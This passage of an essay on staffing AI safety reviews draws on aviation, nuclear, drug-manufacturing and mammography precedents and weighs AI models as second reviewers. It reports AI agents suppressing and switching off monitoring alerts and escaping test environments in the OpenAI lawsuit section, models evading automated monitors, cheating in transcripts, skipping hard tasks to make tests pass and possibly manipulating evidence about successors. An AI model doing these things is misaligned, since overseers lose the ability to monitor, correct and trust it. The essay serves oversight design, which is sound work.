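| Washington's combined positions | The local controller also handled the helicopters | An assistant with more to monitor |
| Barings in Singapore | The trader also ran settlement | Staff who worked for the trader |

In the only row with a good safety record, most of the work disappeared and a second person remained. An AI developer can check whether a proposed merger would do the same by listing what the departing person did in an ordinary week. A reviewer might, for example, spend five hours checking that logs are complete and 20 hours reading transcripts. A simple program could take over the first task, since it only has to match each test run to a log. But if the evaluator who ran the tests takes over the transcripts, that work still has to be done, and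 the evaluator would be checking their own conclusions.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

The three cases can show how a missing person may contribute to a disaster, but not how often this happens. They were picked by their outcome, which makes any habit that preceded a disaster look dangerous, even if it was just as common on ordinary days. For example, nobody wrote a detailed report on the thousands of nights when one controller handled Zurich's traffic without an accident.

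A better estimate would compare the rate of near misses when posts were combined with the rate when they were separate, using hours that were equally busy. Supervisors mostly combine positions when traffic is light, and light traffic should produce fewer near misses. So if a tower combines its positions for 60 per cent of its working hours and 60 per cent of near misses fall in those hours, the figures would suggest that combining positions adds risk, even though they appear to show no difference.

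A long record without accidents can mislead too. Suppose that having one controller work alone led to a collision on one night in 10,000, an unacceptable rate for air traffic control. A centre that did this every night for ten years would still have a 69 per cent chance of avoiding a collision, and its managers could sincerely believe that experience had proved the arrangement safe.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

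The public record on AI developers is much thinner than these investigations, and most of it concerns OpenAI. It consists of some undisputed facts, press reports that the company rejects, and allegations that no court has tested.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after setting it up to study how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. In October 2024, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that could do most human work. The loss of the teams' research and advice may matter a great deal in the long run, but neither team was responsible for approving releases or checking a particular model's test results.

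The Preparedness team was closer to that role because it assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied this, and the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when TNW added the denial to its article on 18 August.

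The two sides agree on how OpenAI now divides the work. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability to improve itself. All report to Saachi Jain, whom it called its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team for about five months, stayed to work on the implications of self-improving AI. No one appears to have lost a job. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether these people still form a team.

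A model that falls just short of the danger level in both cybersecurity and self-improvement might be more dangerous than either result suggests. A single team would probably discuss the two results together. Jain is now well placed to consider them together, but she also manages the people who produced them, and since July the safety teams have been under the same leader as research.

There is also a case for dividing the work by subject. TNW points out that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers can get problems fixed. By the test the airliners suggest, OpenAI seems to have reassigned the Preparedness team's tasks, since it says it has research leaders for the main subjects. But the statement named only Jain, and OpenAI hasn't published a list that would show whether it dropped any tasks. It is also unclear whether someone who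 didn't produce a subject leader's conclusions has to check them before they go to the Safety Advisory Group.

Leike told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", much as he had said when he resigned. He knew the company well but had left two years before the dispute and joined its competitor Anthropic. His opinion is some evidence about OpenAI's priorities in 2024 and much weaker evidence about a reorganisation in 2026.

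### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a case centered on the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had knowingly chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" and fast development over safety and accountability.

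California claims that OpenAI misled consumers about how safely it tests its models and created a public nuisance, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state wants a court to order safer testing and make the company pay for its violations. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the disputed practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including one from October that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

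OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested any of the allegations.

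TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports the state's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office says the company has admitted to at least 80 such cases. If so, the dispute may be about how serious they were. The claim about OpenAI's culture is harder to prove. A court would need to see who objected to risky tests, how managers responded, and whether they put a release date ahead of a known danger. Neither the Associated Press nor Reuters mentions the disbanded teams in its account of the suit, so the case as they describe it does not depend on those teams being closed.

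In the same week, OpenAI named the four outside organisations that will assess its work. Transluce will look for gaps in the evaluations OpenAI runs on its models' alignment after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That work is close to a reviewer's job. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord it signed in September, so they were not necessarily a response to the lawsuit. They also cover selected questions for a limited time, while an internal reviewer has to be available for every model.

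### Whether the closures did any harm

No public evidence links a specific harm to OpenAI's team closures. The reported end of the Preparedness team can't have caused the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack took place between 11 and 13 July and the *Financial Times* dates the closure to the end of that month. TNW describes the breakout as lasting months, while TheWrap says the attack itself took about two and a half days, but on either account it came before the closure.

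If anything, the order of events counts against the idea that a dedicated team would have prevented the attack. The team still existed when OpenAI underestimated what its model could do and tested it without monitoring. In early August, after the team's reported closure, the company slowed work on its next model because of its cyber capabilities, so someone at OpenAI could still hold back a dangerous project. TNW, which is critical of the reorganisation, accepts that the sequence doesn't prove a connection.

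A case against the earlier closures would have to be more indirect. If the Superalignment team had continued its research, OpenAI might have had better ways of supervising its agents by 2026. But the researchers who moved to other teams or companies may have done much of the same work there, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the team had stayed together.

The lack of a proven link is also only weak evidence that the closures were harmless. The BFU could find out when the second controller left the room, and the NTSB could ask the supervisor why he had not separated the positions. There is no comparable public account of who assessed OpenAI's model before the July tests, whether anyone asked for monitoring, and who would answer such a request now. The California case could reveal some of this, but according to The Vanguard USA, the state complains that OpenAI has so far answered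 its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

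## Using an AI model as the second reviewer

A developer that is short of reviewers could give the second review to an AI model. A model can start on a report at any hour, and several copies can work at once, so reports don't have to wait. It can also read all 1,000 transcripts from a test when a human reviewer has time for only 200, and it costs far less than hiring another reviewer. The added risk depends on what the human reviewers stop doing.

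| Use | What the model does | What happens if it misses a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Scores every transcript or report, so that people can spend most of their time on the worrying ones | A person may still find the fault, but will spend less time looking |
| Second opinion | Judges the same evidence as a human reviewer, and an objection from either one counts | The human reviewer is as likely to find it as before |
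| Replacement | Takes the place of a human reviewer | Only the remaining reviewer can find it, if there is one |

### A trial in breast screening

The best evidence that software can take over some second checks comes from medicine. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Breast radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The university's MASAI trial tested whether software could select which mammograms need a second reader.

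*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in which 105,934 Swedish women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the program Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after reading the images themselves, but they could see the overall score from the start.

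| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group and found cancer at a 29 per cent higher rate, without a significant increase in false alarms. Extra detections might include cancers that would never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

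Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12 per cent fewer than the 1.76 in the other group. The uncertainty ranged from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The investigators had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, so it passed, but they did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

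For safety, they had also required the AI group's detection rate to exceed three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual five, according to Healthcare in Europe. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of about 80,000 women found 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group, and the trial continued.

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested more directly whether AI could replace radiologists. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist and an AI program found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists did, with an uncertainty range from no difference to 9 per cent more. The program alone found 2 per cent fewer than the two radiologists, with a range from 7 per cent fewer to 4 per cent more. The trial also tested the program as a third reader alongside two radiologists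 who could not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement was better than the conventional method.

### How far safety review resembles breast screening

If safety review worked like breast screening, using a model would greatly reduce the number of reviews needed. The two hypothetical reviewers receive eight reports a week and can manage ten reviews. Reviewing every report twice would take 16 reviews. If a model picked out the riskiest tenth of reports for a second review, they would have 8.8 to do on average.

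The MASAI trial could measure whether the software worked because biopsies settled the cases that radiologists recalled, and two years of follow-up revealed cancers that the radiologists had missed. AI safety reviewers have no equivalent of a biopsy to check their conclusions. If a reviewer wrongly accepts that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the mistake may come to light only when someone uses that ability, or never.

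A developer can't use a case to measure an AI reviewer's accuracy if even experts don't know the right answer, because there is no agreed answer to compare the reviewer's verdict with. One such case was Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model's scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that it could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic then relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

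The task in MASAI was also stable. The mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and the investigators used one version of the software throughout. A change of version can matter even in this setting. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version of one screening program gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older version. In a safety review, the reviewing model, the model under review and the tests may all change within a few months. Unlike a tumour, the model under review may also behave differently when it detects a test.

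Finally, the investigators needed about 100,000 women because cancer is rare. A team that receives eight reports a week sees about 400 a year. If one in 20 has a serious fault, the team has only 20 faults a year on which to compare an AI reviewer with a human one. Planting faults in old reports helps, but a model that caught 40 out of 40 planted faults could still miss up to 7 per cent of similar ones, at the 95 per cent confidence level. It might also do worse on faults that nobody thought to plant.

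Some parts of a review are closer to reading mammograms. A test run may produce thousands of transcripts, and a model can search them for cases where the tested model connected to a computer outside its closed environment. People can check its answers against the network logs. Judging whether a test would have detected an ability is different because there are few cases and no similar record to check against. The MASAI results therefore support using AI to sort transcripts much more than using it to replace the person who writes the opinion.

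### Models that make the same mistakes

A developer can have several models review a report for little extra money, but they may miss the same problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

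After the researchers controlled for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger. Choosing a model from another company therefore reduces this agreement, but most of it remains. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

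These percentages don't show how many of one model's misses another would repeat, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. In a safety review, where the verdict may simply be "fault" or "no fault", a developer needs to know how often both fail on the same case. A measure called error consistency captures this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

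Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The second model then misses 55 per cent of what the first misses, which is "high dependence" on the nuclear engineers' scale. A developer can calculate κ for a human and a model in the same way.

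Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to reflect how much probability each model gives to each answer. They applied it to 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. Question difficulty did not seem to explain much of the trend.

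They also had nine models judge written answers from 39 others, without giving the judges an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Some of the difference in marks was deserved, since more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. Even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67 per cent. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 per cent.

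Both studies used models that are now well over a year old and relied mostly on questions with a fixed set of answers. Goel and colleagues point out that the correlations they found do not prove that similarity causes the bias. Models may or may not make more varied mistakes when reviewing a long report than when choosing among four answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which covers a narrow field, reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. A developer that uses several AI reviewers should therefore not let the majority decide. It can instead send a case to a person whenever any model objects, which lets it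 act on a correct objection even when most of the models miss the problem, but gives the person more false alarms to deal with.

None of these three studies compared the models' mistakes with those of human reviewers, a comparison that matters most when a model reviews alongside a human. The mammography results are encouraging, since a radiologist and a program together did at least as well as two radiologists. In an AI company, however, the evaluators may have used a model to write the test and draft the report. An AI reviewer from the same model family could then miss the same mistakes as that model, and a human who had used neither model would be a better second check.

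### When a model helps to assess itself

A developer's newest model is often its best programmer, so its staff will want to use that model to repair the tests they are running on it. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems.

Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use such work to influence the systems meant to measure it. The company did not think the risk was significant in this case because it considered its current training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular if it relies on tests that the model had helped to repair. The same system card reports that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at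 completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors.

Other checks did not depend entirely on the model. Outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested it. Within Anthropic, a separate team reviewed the report on its dangerous capabilities before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made their decision. These checks make it less likely that the model distorted the overall assessment, but a reviewer who reads only the report would not notice a small change in the code that produced the scores.

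A model can spoil a test without having harmful goals. Suppose an evaluator asks it to fix a script that keeps crashing, and it skips the tasks that cause the crash. If those are the hardest tasks, the score no longer shows whether the model can do them. Anthropic warned that teams in a hurry may "accept code changes they don't fully understand". In *Claude Opus 4.6* (thezvi), the commentator Peter Wildeford credits Anthropic with publishing more than most companies would, but argues that transparency can't replace oversight and calls for outside evaluators with real authority.

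Using an older model to assess its successor avoids the most direct conflict of interest, but the older model may underrate the newer one. Kim and colleagues found that judge models underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they mark correct answers as wrong on questions they would have answered incorrectly. If an older model judges whether a newer one's plan for a cyberattack would work, it may reject a plan that would succeed, making the newer model look less dangerous than it is. They also found that judges tend to overrate weaker or similar models. That error would be safer in the cyberattack test, because it would exaggerate the danger, but not in a test of whether a model behaves honestly.

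Models already help to shape their successors. In an experiment on automated safety research, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct bad behaviour in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a training method that closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on the safety tests. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent of it. Anthropic cautions that these tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use.

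Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addresses the problem for AI systems that can automate or greatly accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Once such systems exist, AI might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and also be good at deception. The policy therefore recommends that developers meet very high standards of evidence and consider whether "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems could have manipulated it. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

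The policy also says that AI systems used extensively inside AI companies may have the opportunity to manipulate the evidence about their successors' safety "in the near term". Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. This would cover far more than people could read, but if the analysing model is closely related to the models it monitors, Anthropic will need a way to check it that doesn't rely on any of them.

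A developer can keep using the model's help but reduce the conflict by having someone who understands each change to a test approve it, then running the repaired test on an older model whose score is already known. If the old model's score changes, someone has to explain why before the new model's score counts. An unchanged score is reassuring but doesn't prove the repair is sound, because a fault might affect only tasks the old model could never do.

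### Rules for counting an AI reviewer

Where possible, a developer should use another company's model as the reviewer, and not one that is a modified copy of the developer's own models under another name. However, the transcripts may contain dangerous information or trade secrets that the developer won't want to send to a competitor. It could instead run another company's openly available model on its own computers, though such a model may be less capable. The developer should test both the outside model and its own on known faults, because its own may catch more if it is more capable.

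**The reviewers, not the evaluators or the product team, should control the model's instructions.** An AI model has no bonus or promotion at stake, but whoever runs it can reword the question until it approves the report. To prevent this, the reviewers should lock the model version and instructions before they see the results, and the system should log every run, including stopped and repeated runs.

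People should also read a random sample of the cases that the model passes. Otherwise, the developer can't tell how many faults the model missed. In the safety research experiment, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of Claude models at work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that these 39 cases were most of the cheating, because a model's attempts to misbehave still tend to show in its written reasoning. It warned that this might not hold for future models.

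A sample would give a firmer answer. If people read 200 of the roughly 1,560 transcripts that the monitor passed and found no cheating, there could still be up to about 20 cases among the rest, at 95 per cent confidence. The monitor might then have caught only two-thirds of the total. Reading 800 would lower that upper limit to about four. A developer should therefore decide how many misses it could tolerate before deciding how many transcripts people will read.

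The human reviewer should file an opinion before seeing the model's verdict, so that the verdict doesn't influence it. MASAI hid the marks on the mammograms for the same reason. Each objection from the model should then go to a named person, who has to give a reason for dismissing it, because the model can't take an objection to the board itself.

**An AI model should not count as an independent second reviewer unless measured results support it.** If a developer's rules require two reviewers, one person and a model should count as one reviewer with a useful tool. To count the model as the second reviewer, the developer would need to show, on realistic reports with known faults, that a person and the model together miss no more faults than two people do. The developer should set the acceptable miss rate before the test, as the MASAI trial did, and bring back the second person if the measured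 rate is higher.

Such a result would apply only to the kind of case the developer had tested and the exact model version it had used. A good record of checking transcripts for unauthorised network connections does not justify using the model to judge biological tests. The developer should repeat the measurement whenever it changes the model or its instructions, and should keep enough trained people to take the work back from the model.

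## What to do when a reviewer is missing

A reviewer may fall ill, resign or move to another team while reports are waiting for their opinion. The remaining staff then have to decide quickly what can go ahead, often under pressure from whoever wants the release. They will decide better if the developer has already agreed on a procedure. They should record the gap, sort the waiting decisions by how easily each can be undone, and hold any that can't be undone. For the rest, they should choose a substitute, set an end date for the arrangement, and later review the decisions that went ahead.

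### A table written in advance

US nuclear plants already have such procedures. The NRC publishes standard technical specifications, which plant owners adapt into the operating limits in their licences. The version for Westinghouse reactors, in the NRC's *RHR and Coolant Circulation*, is mostly tables listing what might be missing, what operators must then do, and how soon. For example, if no cooling loop is running while the reactor is open for refuelling and the water is low, operators must immediately start restoring one and stop anything that would dilute the boron in the coolant. They must also close the equipment hatch within four hours.

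The specifications also apply the two-hour allowance for a short shift crew, mentioned earlier, to the radiation protection technician, who must be on site whenever there is fuel in the reactor. An AI developer can't replace a reviewer in two hours, so it needs a longer limit. But it can likewise require that the absence be unexpected, which excludes a holiday booked months earlier, and that the search for a replacement start at once.

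A nuclear plant manager must name in writing who takes over when they are absent. A shift supervisor who leaves the control room while the reactor is running or still hot must hand command to someone with a senior operator's licence. Once the reactor is cold, an ordinary operator's licence is enough. An AI developer could likewise require higher qualifications of a stand-in who reviews a new model than of one who reviews a small update.

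### Recording the gap and sorting the decisions

The record should give the date the gap began, the duties nobody is covering, the reports that are waiting, and the name of the person looking for a replacement. It should also include partial absences, because a reviewer who spends four days a week helping with an incident is still on the staff list but finishes hardly any reports.

The team can sort the waiting decisions by what it could still do if someone found a fault a week later. If the company has published a model's files, it can do almost nothing, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it but can't reverse any harm users have already done with it. A change to a test's scoring is easy to undo, because evaluators can rescore the same transcripts.

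The harm a delay would cause also matters. FDA's *CGMP for Phase 1 Investigational Drugs* (2008) covers drugs made for the first trials in people. Some of them, such as those made from living cells, would spoil before a sterility test was finished, so the manufacturer may release them on the basis of quicker tests. If the sterility test later finds contamination, the manufacturer should investigate and notify the person responsible for the trial. The closest case in AI safety is an urgent repair. If attackers have found a way around a filter, operators should tighten it at once and have someone review the change the next day. A planned release date is not a comparable reason to skip a check, because a new model does not spoil if its release is delayed.

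When a reviewer is missing, sign-off should be held by default. If the system blocks sign-off until the required opinions are on file, nobody has to argue for a delay, and anyone who wants to go ahead without them has to ask for a waiver.

### Who may grant a waiver

Whoever wants the release should not grant the waiver. They would feel the effects of a delay immediately, whereas a missed fault might never be discovered, and if it were, other people would probably suffer most of the harm. They would also be tempted to judge a release easy to undo.

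In the hypothetical twelve-person team, this rules out the head of product. It should also rule out the approver, who could otherwise excuse herself from hearing a reviewer's objections. A risk officer outside research and product would be a better choice, with a deputy named in writing. Internal auditors should not grant waivers either, because they will later have to judge whether the waivers were justified.

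The NRC's rules for waiving its limits on working hours show how to make a waiver harder to misuse. Under eCFR's *Waivers and exceptions*, a shift manager or senior site manager must first determine that the extra hours are necessary for safety or site security. A supervisor then meets the worker, no more than four hours before the work starts, to judge whether that person can do it safely. The supervisor must consider at least the past 14 days of the person's work, the time of day and whether tiredness could affect important tasks. The plant must record the circumstances, the work and period the waiver covers, and the reasons for both judgements. It must also, as far as practicable, use waivers only for circumstances it could not reasonably have controlled.

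The shift manager helps to run the plant and so is not a disinterested judge, but the rule limits the acceptable reasons for a waiver and requires a second judgement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also bars whoever evaluated or approved a waiver from assessing whether fatigue contributed to an accident during work under it. An AI developer should likewise give the later review to someone who did not grant the waiver.

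A developer could reasonably accept a staff shortage as a reason for a waiver when it can undo the decision within hours, and accept only an urgent safety need when it can't. If it accepted only safety reasons in every case, it would grant very few waivers, and harmless updates would be delayed until a reviewer was available.

### Four substitutes, from best to worst

| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses | Suitable for |
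|---|---|---|---|
| Trained colleague from another team | A person's judgement, a fresh view and knowledge of the company's systems | Some skill, and independence from the company | Most reports |
| Outside reviewer under a standing agreement | A person's judgement and independence from the company's managers | Speed and familiarity with the systems | Decisions that are hard to undo |
| AI reviewer, with people checking a sample | Speed and the ability to read every transcript | Reliable judgement of whether a test could have found the fault | Repetitive decisions that are easy to undo |
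| The same person, after a delay | A chance to notice slips | Almost all independence | Minor decisions that cannot wait |

A trained colleague is the first choice to fill in because she can often start the same day. She needs to be trained before the shortage, since training her during it would take up the remaining reviewer's time. Reviewing one report a month would keep her in practice. Her manager should not be responsible for the release, and she must not have worked on the model or its tests.

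An outside reviewer is the better choice when pressure from inside the company is the main concern, as it is just before a major release. An agreement made in advance should cover confidentiality, access to logs, how soon the reviewer can start, and a fee that does not depend on the verdict. The developer remains responsible for the decision. The FDA similarly holds both drug companies and the contractors they hire responsible for proper manufacturing, and it recommends that the companies assess their contractors' quality control.

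An AI reviewer ranks third because it may share blind spots with the model that helped write the test. Under a waiver, it can sort reports and raise objections, while people check a random sample of what it passes.

Rechecking one's own work after a delay is the weakest substitute for a separate reviewer. An evaluator who returns to her script after two days may notice a typing error she had missed, but if she limited each attempt to 30 steps, she will probably still think 30 was enough. Repeating a calculation by another method works a little better than rereading it. Nobody should rely on self-review for a decision that can't be undone.

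### When rules let one person hold two posts

Some developers are always short of reviewers because they are small. Regulators have allowed one person to hold more than one post in such cases, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear plants added a shift technical adviser, an engineer who helps the shift supervisor understand what is happening in an emergency. In October 1985, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) policy statement let plants either keep a separate adviser or combine the post with that of a senior operator, who had to be the shift supervisor or assistant supervisor and qualified for both jobs. An advisory committee to the NRC had endorsed an earlier version of the idea, while noting that it moved away from an adviser independent of the operations staff. The NRC's staff expected the merger to improve the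 diagnosis of problems on each shift and bring engineers and operators closer together.

The NRC did not accept every combination of duties. At the Vermont Yankee plant, the adviser also led the fire brigade. The NRC staff concluded that the two duties were incompatible because a fire could cause an emergency in which the supervisor needed the adviser. Before merging two posts, an AI developer can ask whether one event could require both at once. For example, a serious alert the day before a release would require an operator to deal with it and a reviewer to reconsider the report, so the only operator should not also be the only reviewer.

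Later experience was mixed. The NRC's *Issue 175* records that in 1993, 79 sites still had a separate adviser, but at 20 of them the adviser was only on call. NRC staff doubted that someone on call would know enough about the state of the plant. Some plants also gave the adviser other emergency jobs, such as communicator. Every plant owner who responded to an industry survey judged its staffing adequate, measured against two past incidents, but in the NRC's own survey, operators at some plants were worried about coping with complex events. The NRC eventually closed the issue without new requirements because it saw too little basis for them.

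The senior operator who is also the adviser brings engineering knowledge to the control room, but the policy does not have him inspect his own work. This precedent would therefore support having a reviewer also serve as the team's expert on cyberattacks, but not having an evaluator review her own tests.

The FDA's guidance allows the person who makes a batch of a drug for an early trial to also decide whether to release it in "very limited circumstances", such as in some small operations. The FDA strongly recommends that another qualified person who was not involved in making the drug periodically review the records. As further safeguards, the company must send the FDA information about how it makes the drug, and the FDA can put the trial on hold.

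This flexibility also ends as the drug progresses. Once a company has made the drug for a later-stage trial or lawfully sold it, the full manufacturing rules apply, even if the company then starts another small early trial. An AI developer with three employees could adopt the same principle. One employee might both test and approve a model for a few dozen trial users, while an outsider reads the records every month. Before a public release, someone else would have to review the tests.

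ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard that gives guidance on the security controls in ISO 27001, similarly suggests monitoring, audit trails and supervision by managers as alternatives for small organisations that find it hard to separate duties. Audit trails and periodic reviews mostly reveal a mistake after it has happened, so they are poor substitutes when the mistake can't be undone.

### Setting an end date and looking back

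A waiver should end on a fixed date, even if nobody has found a replacement. The NRC's specifications for broken equipment at nuclear plants offer a model. A plant normally has a set time to make the repair. Some plants may calculate a longer period based on the risk at the time, up to 30 days. If something else breaks during that period, the plant must recalculate within 12 hours, and the new period may be shorter.

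The plant must also consider whether whatever disabled one pump could disable a similar one. Until it knows, it must allow for that possibility in the calculation or take extra precautions. The same question is useful when a reviewer resigns. If she left because managers kept pressing her to approve reports, the remaining reviewer is probably under the same pressure, and the developer has lost more than half of its protection. A waiver should also lapse if another safeguard becomes unavailable, such as when the monitoring software is being replaced.

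After the shortage, a reviewer who took no part in the decisions should examine what was approved, forming an opinion before reading the substitute's. If there were only a few decisions, the reviewer can examine them all. If the reviewer finds a serious fault, the developer should undo that decision and recheck everything else the same substitute approved.

### A reviewer leaves three weeks before a release

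Suppose one of the twelve-person team's two reviewers leaves without notice on a Monday, and the company plans to release a new model on the Friday of the third week. The company's rules require two separate opinions before any step it can't fully undo, and one opinion otherwise. The team expects 24 reports in the three weeks, and each opinion takes one working day. Four reports need two opinions, so there are 28 days of work. Two reviewers could have done this in their 30 working days, but the remaining reviewer has only 15.

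The team can call on a trained colleague in the security department and has a standing agreement with an outside reviewer. The risk officer decides as follows:

| Pending item | Can the company undo it? | Decision | Remaining reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reports on the new model's dangerous abilities | Not fully, because customers could misuse the model before its withdrawal | Hold the release until the outside reviewer has given a second opinion on each report | 3 days |
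| One report on publishing an older model's files | No | Hold until the team has two reviewers again | None |
| Two reports on giving 200 employees, instead of 20, access to the new model | Yes, though the model could do damage first | Keep the limit at 20 until the remaining reviewer has judged both reports | 2 days |
| Twelve reports on minor product updates | Yes, within an hour | The security colleague reviews four, and an AI reviewer checks eight under waivers | 4 days |
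| Six research reports on which no decision depends | There is nothing to undo | Postpone the reviews | None |

The colleague can spare two days a week and needs a day and a half per report, so she can review four in the three weeks. The remaining reviewer spends two of her four days on a random sample of two updates that the AI reviewer has checked, and the other two on the AI reviewer's objections. She also needs about two days to brief the substitutes. This brings her total to 11 days and leaves four free, which she will need because reports don't arrive evenly.

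The release needs no waiver, because two qualified people will still judge each report, but it will be late. Suppose the outside reviewer starts on Monday of the third week, when all three reports are ready, and needs two days for each. She finishes on Monday of the fourth week. The evaluators answer her questions on Tuesday, and the approver decides on Wednesday. If nobody finds a serious fault, the release is three working days late.

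Without the standing agreement, the company might have needed four weeks to negotiate a contract and arrange access to the logs. The release would then have been 13 working days late, and the head of product would have had a much stronger reason to ask for a waiver or to suggest that an evaluator give the second opinion.

If one of the eight updates that go ahead under waivers has a fault that the AI reviewer missed, a random sample of two has only a 25 per cent chance of including it. A new reviewer should therefore examine the other six later. Those six updates, the six research reports and the two opinions on the older model's files add up to 14 days of postponed work. In ordinary weeks, a full team finishes about two more reports than it receives, so catching up would take seven weeks.

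The waivers end after 15 working days. If the post is still vacant, the remaining reviewer and the colleague can together review about six of the eight reports that arrive each week. Until the company hires someone, it has to send them two fewer reports a week, which means fewer updates or experiments.

### Keeping waivers from becoming permanent

One objection to this procedure is that it makes a shortage easier to tolerate. If the eight updates cause no trouble, managers may decide they don't need a second reviewer and leave the post vacant. But, as with the night shifts in Zurich, a period without trouble is weak evidence that the second person is unnecessary.

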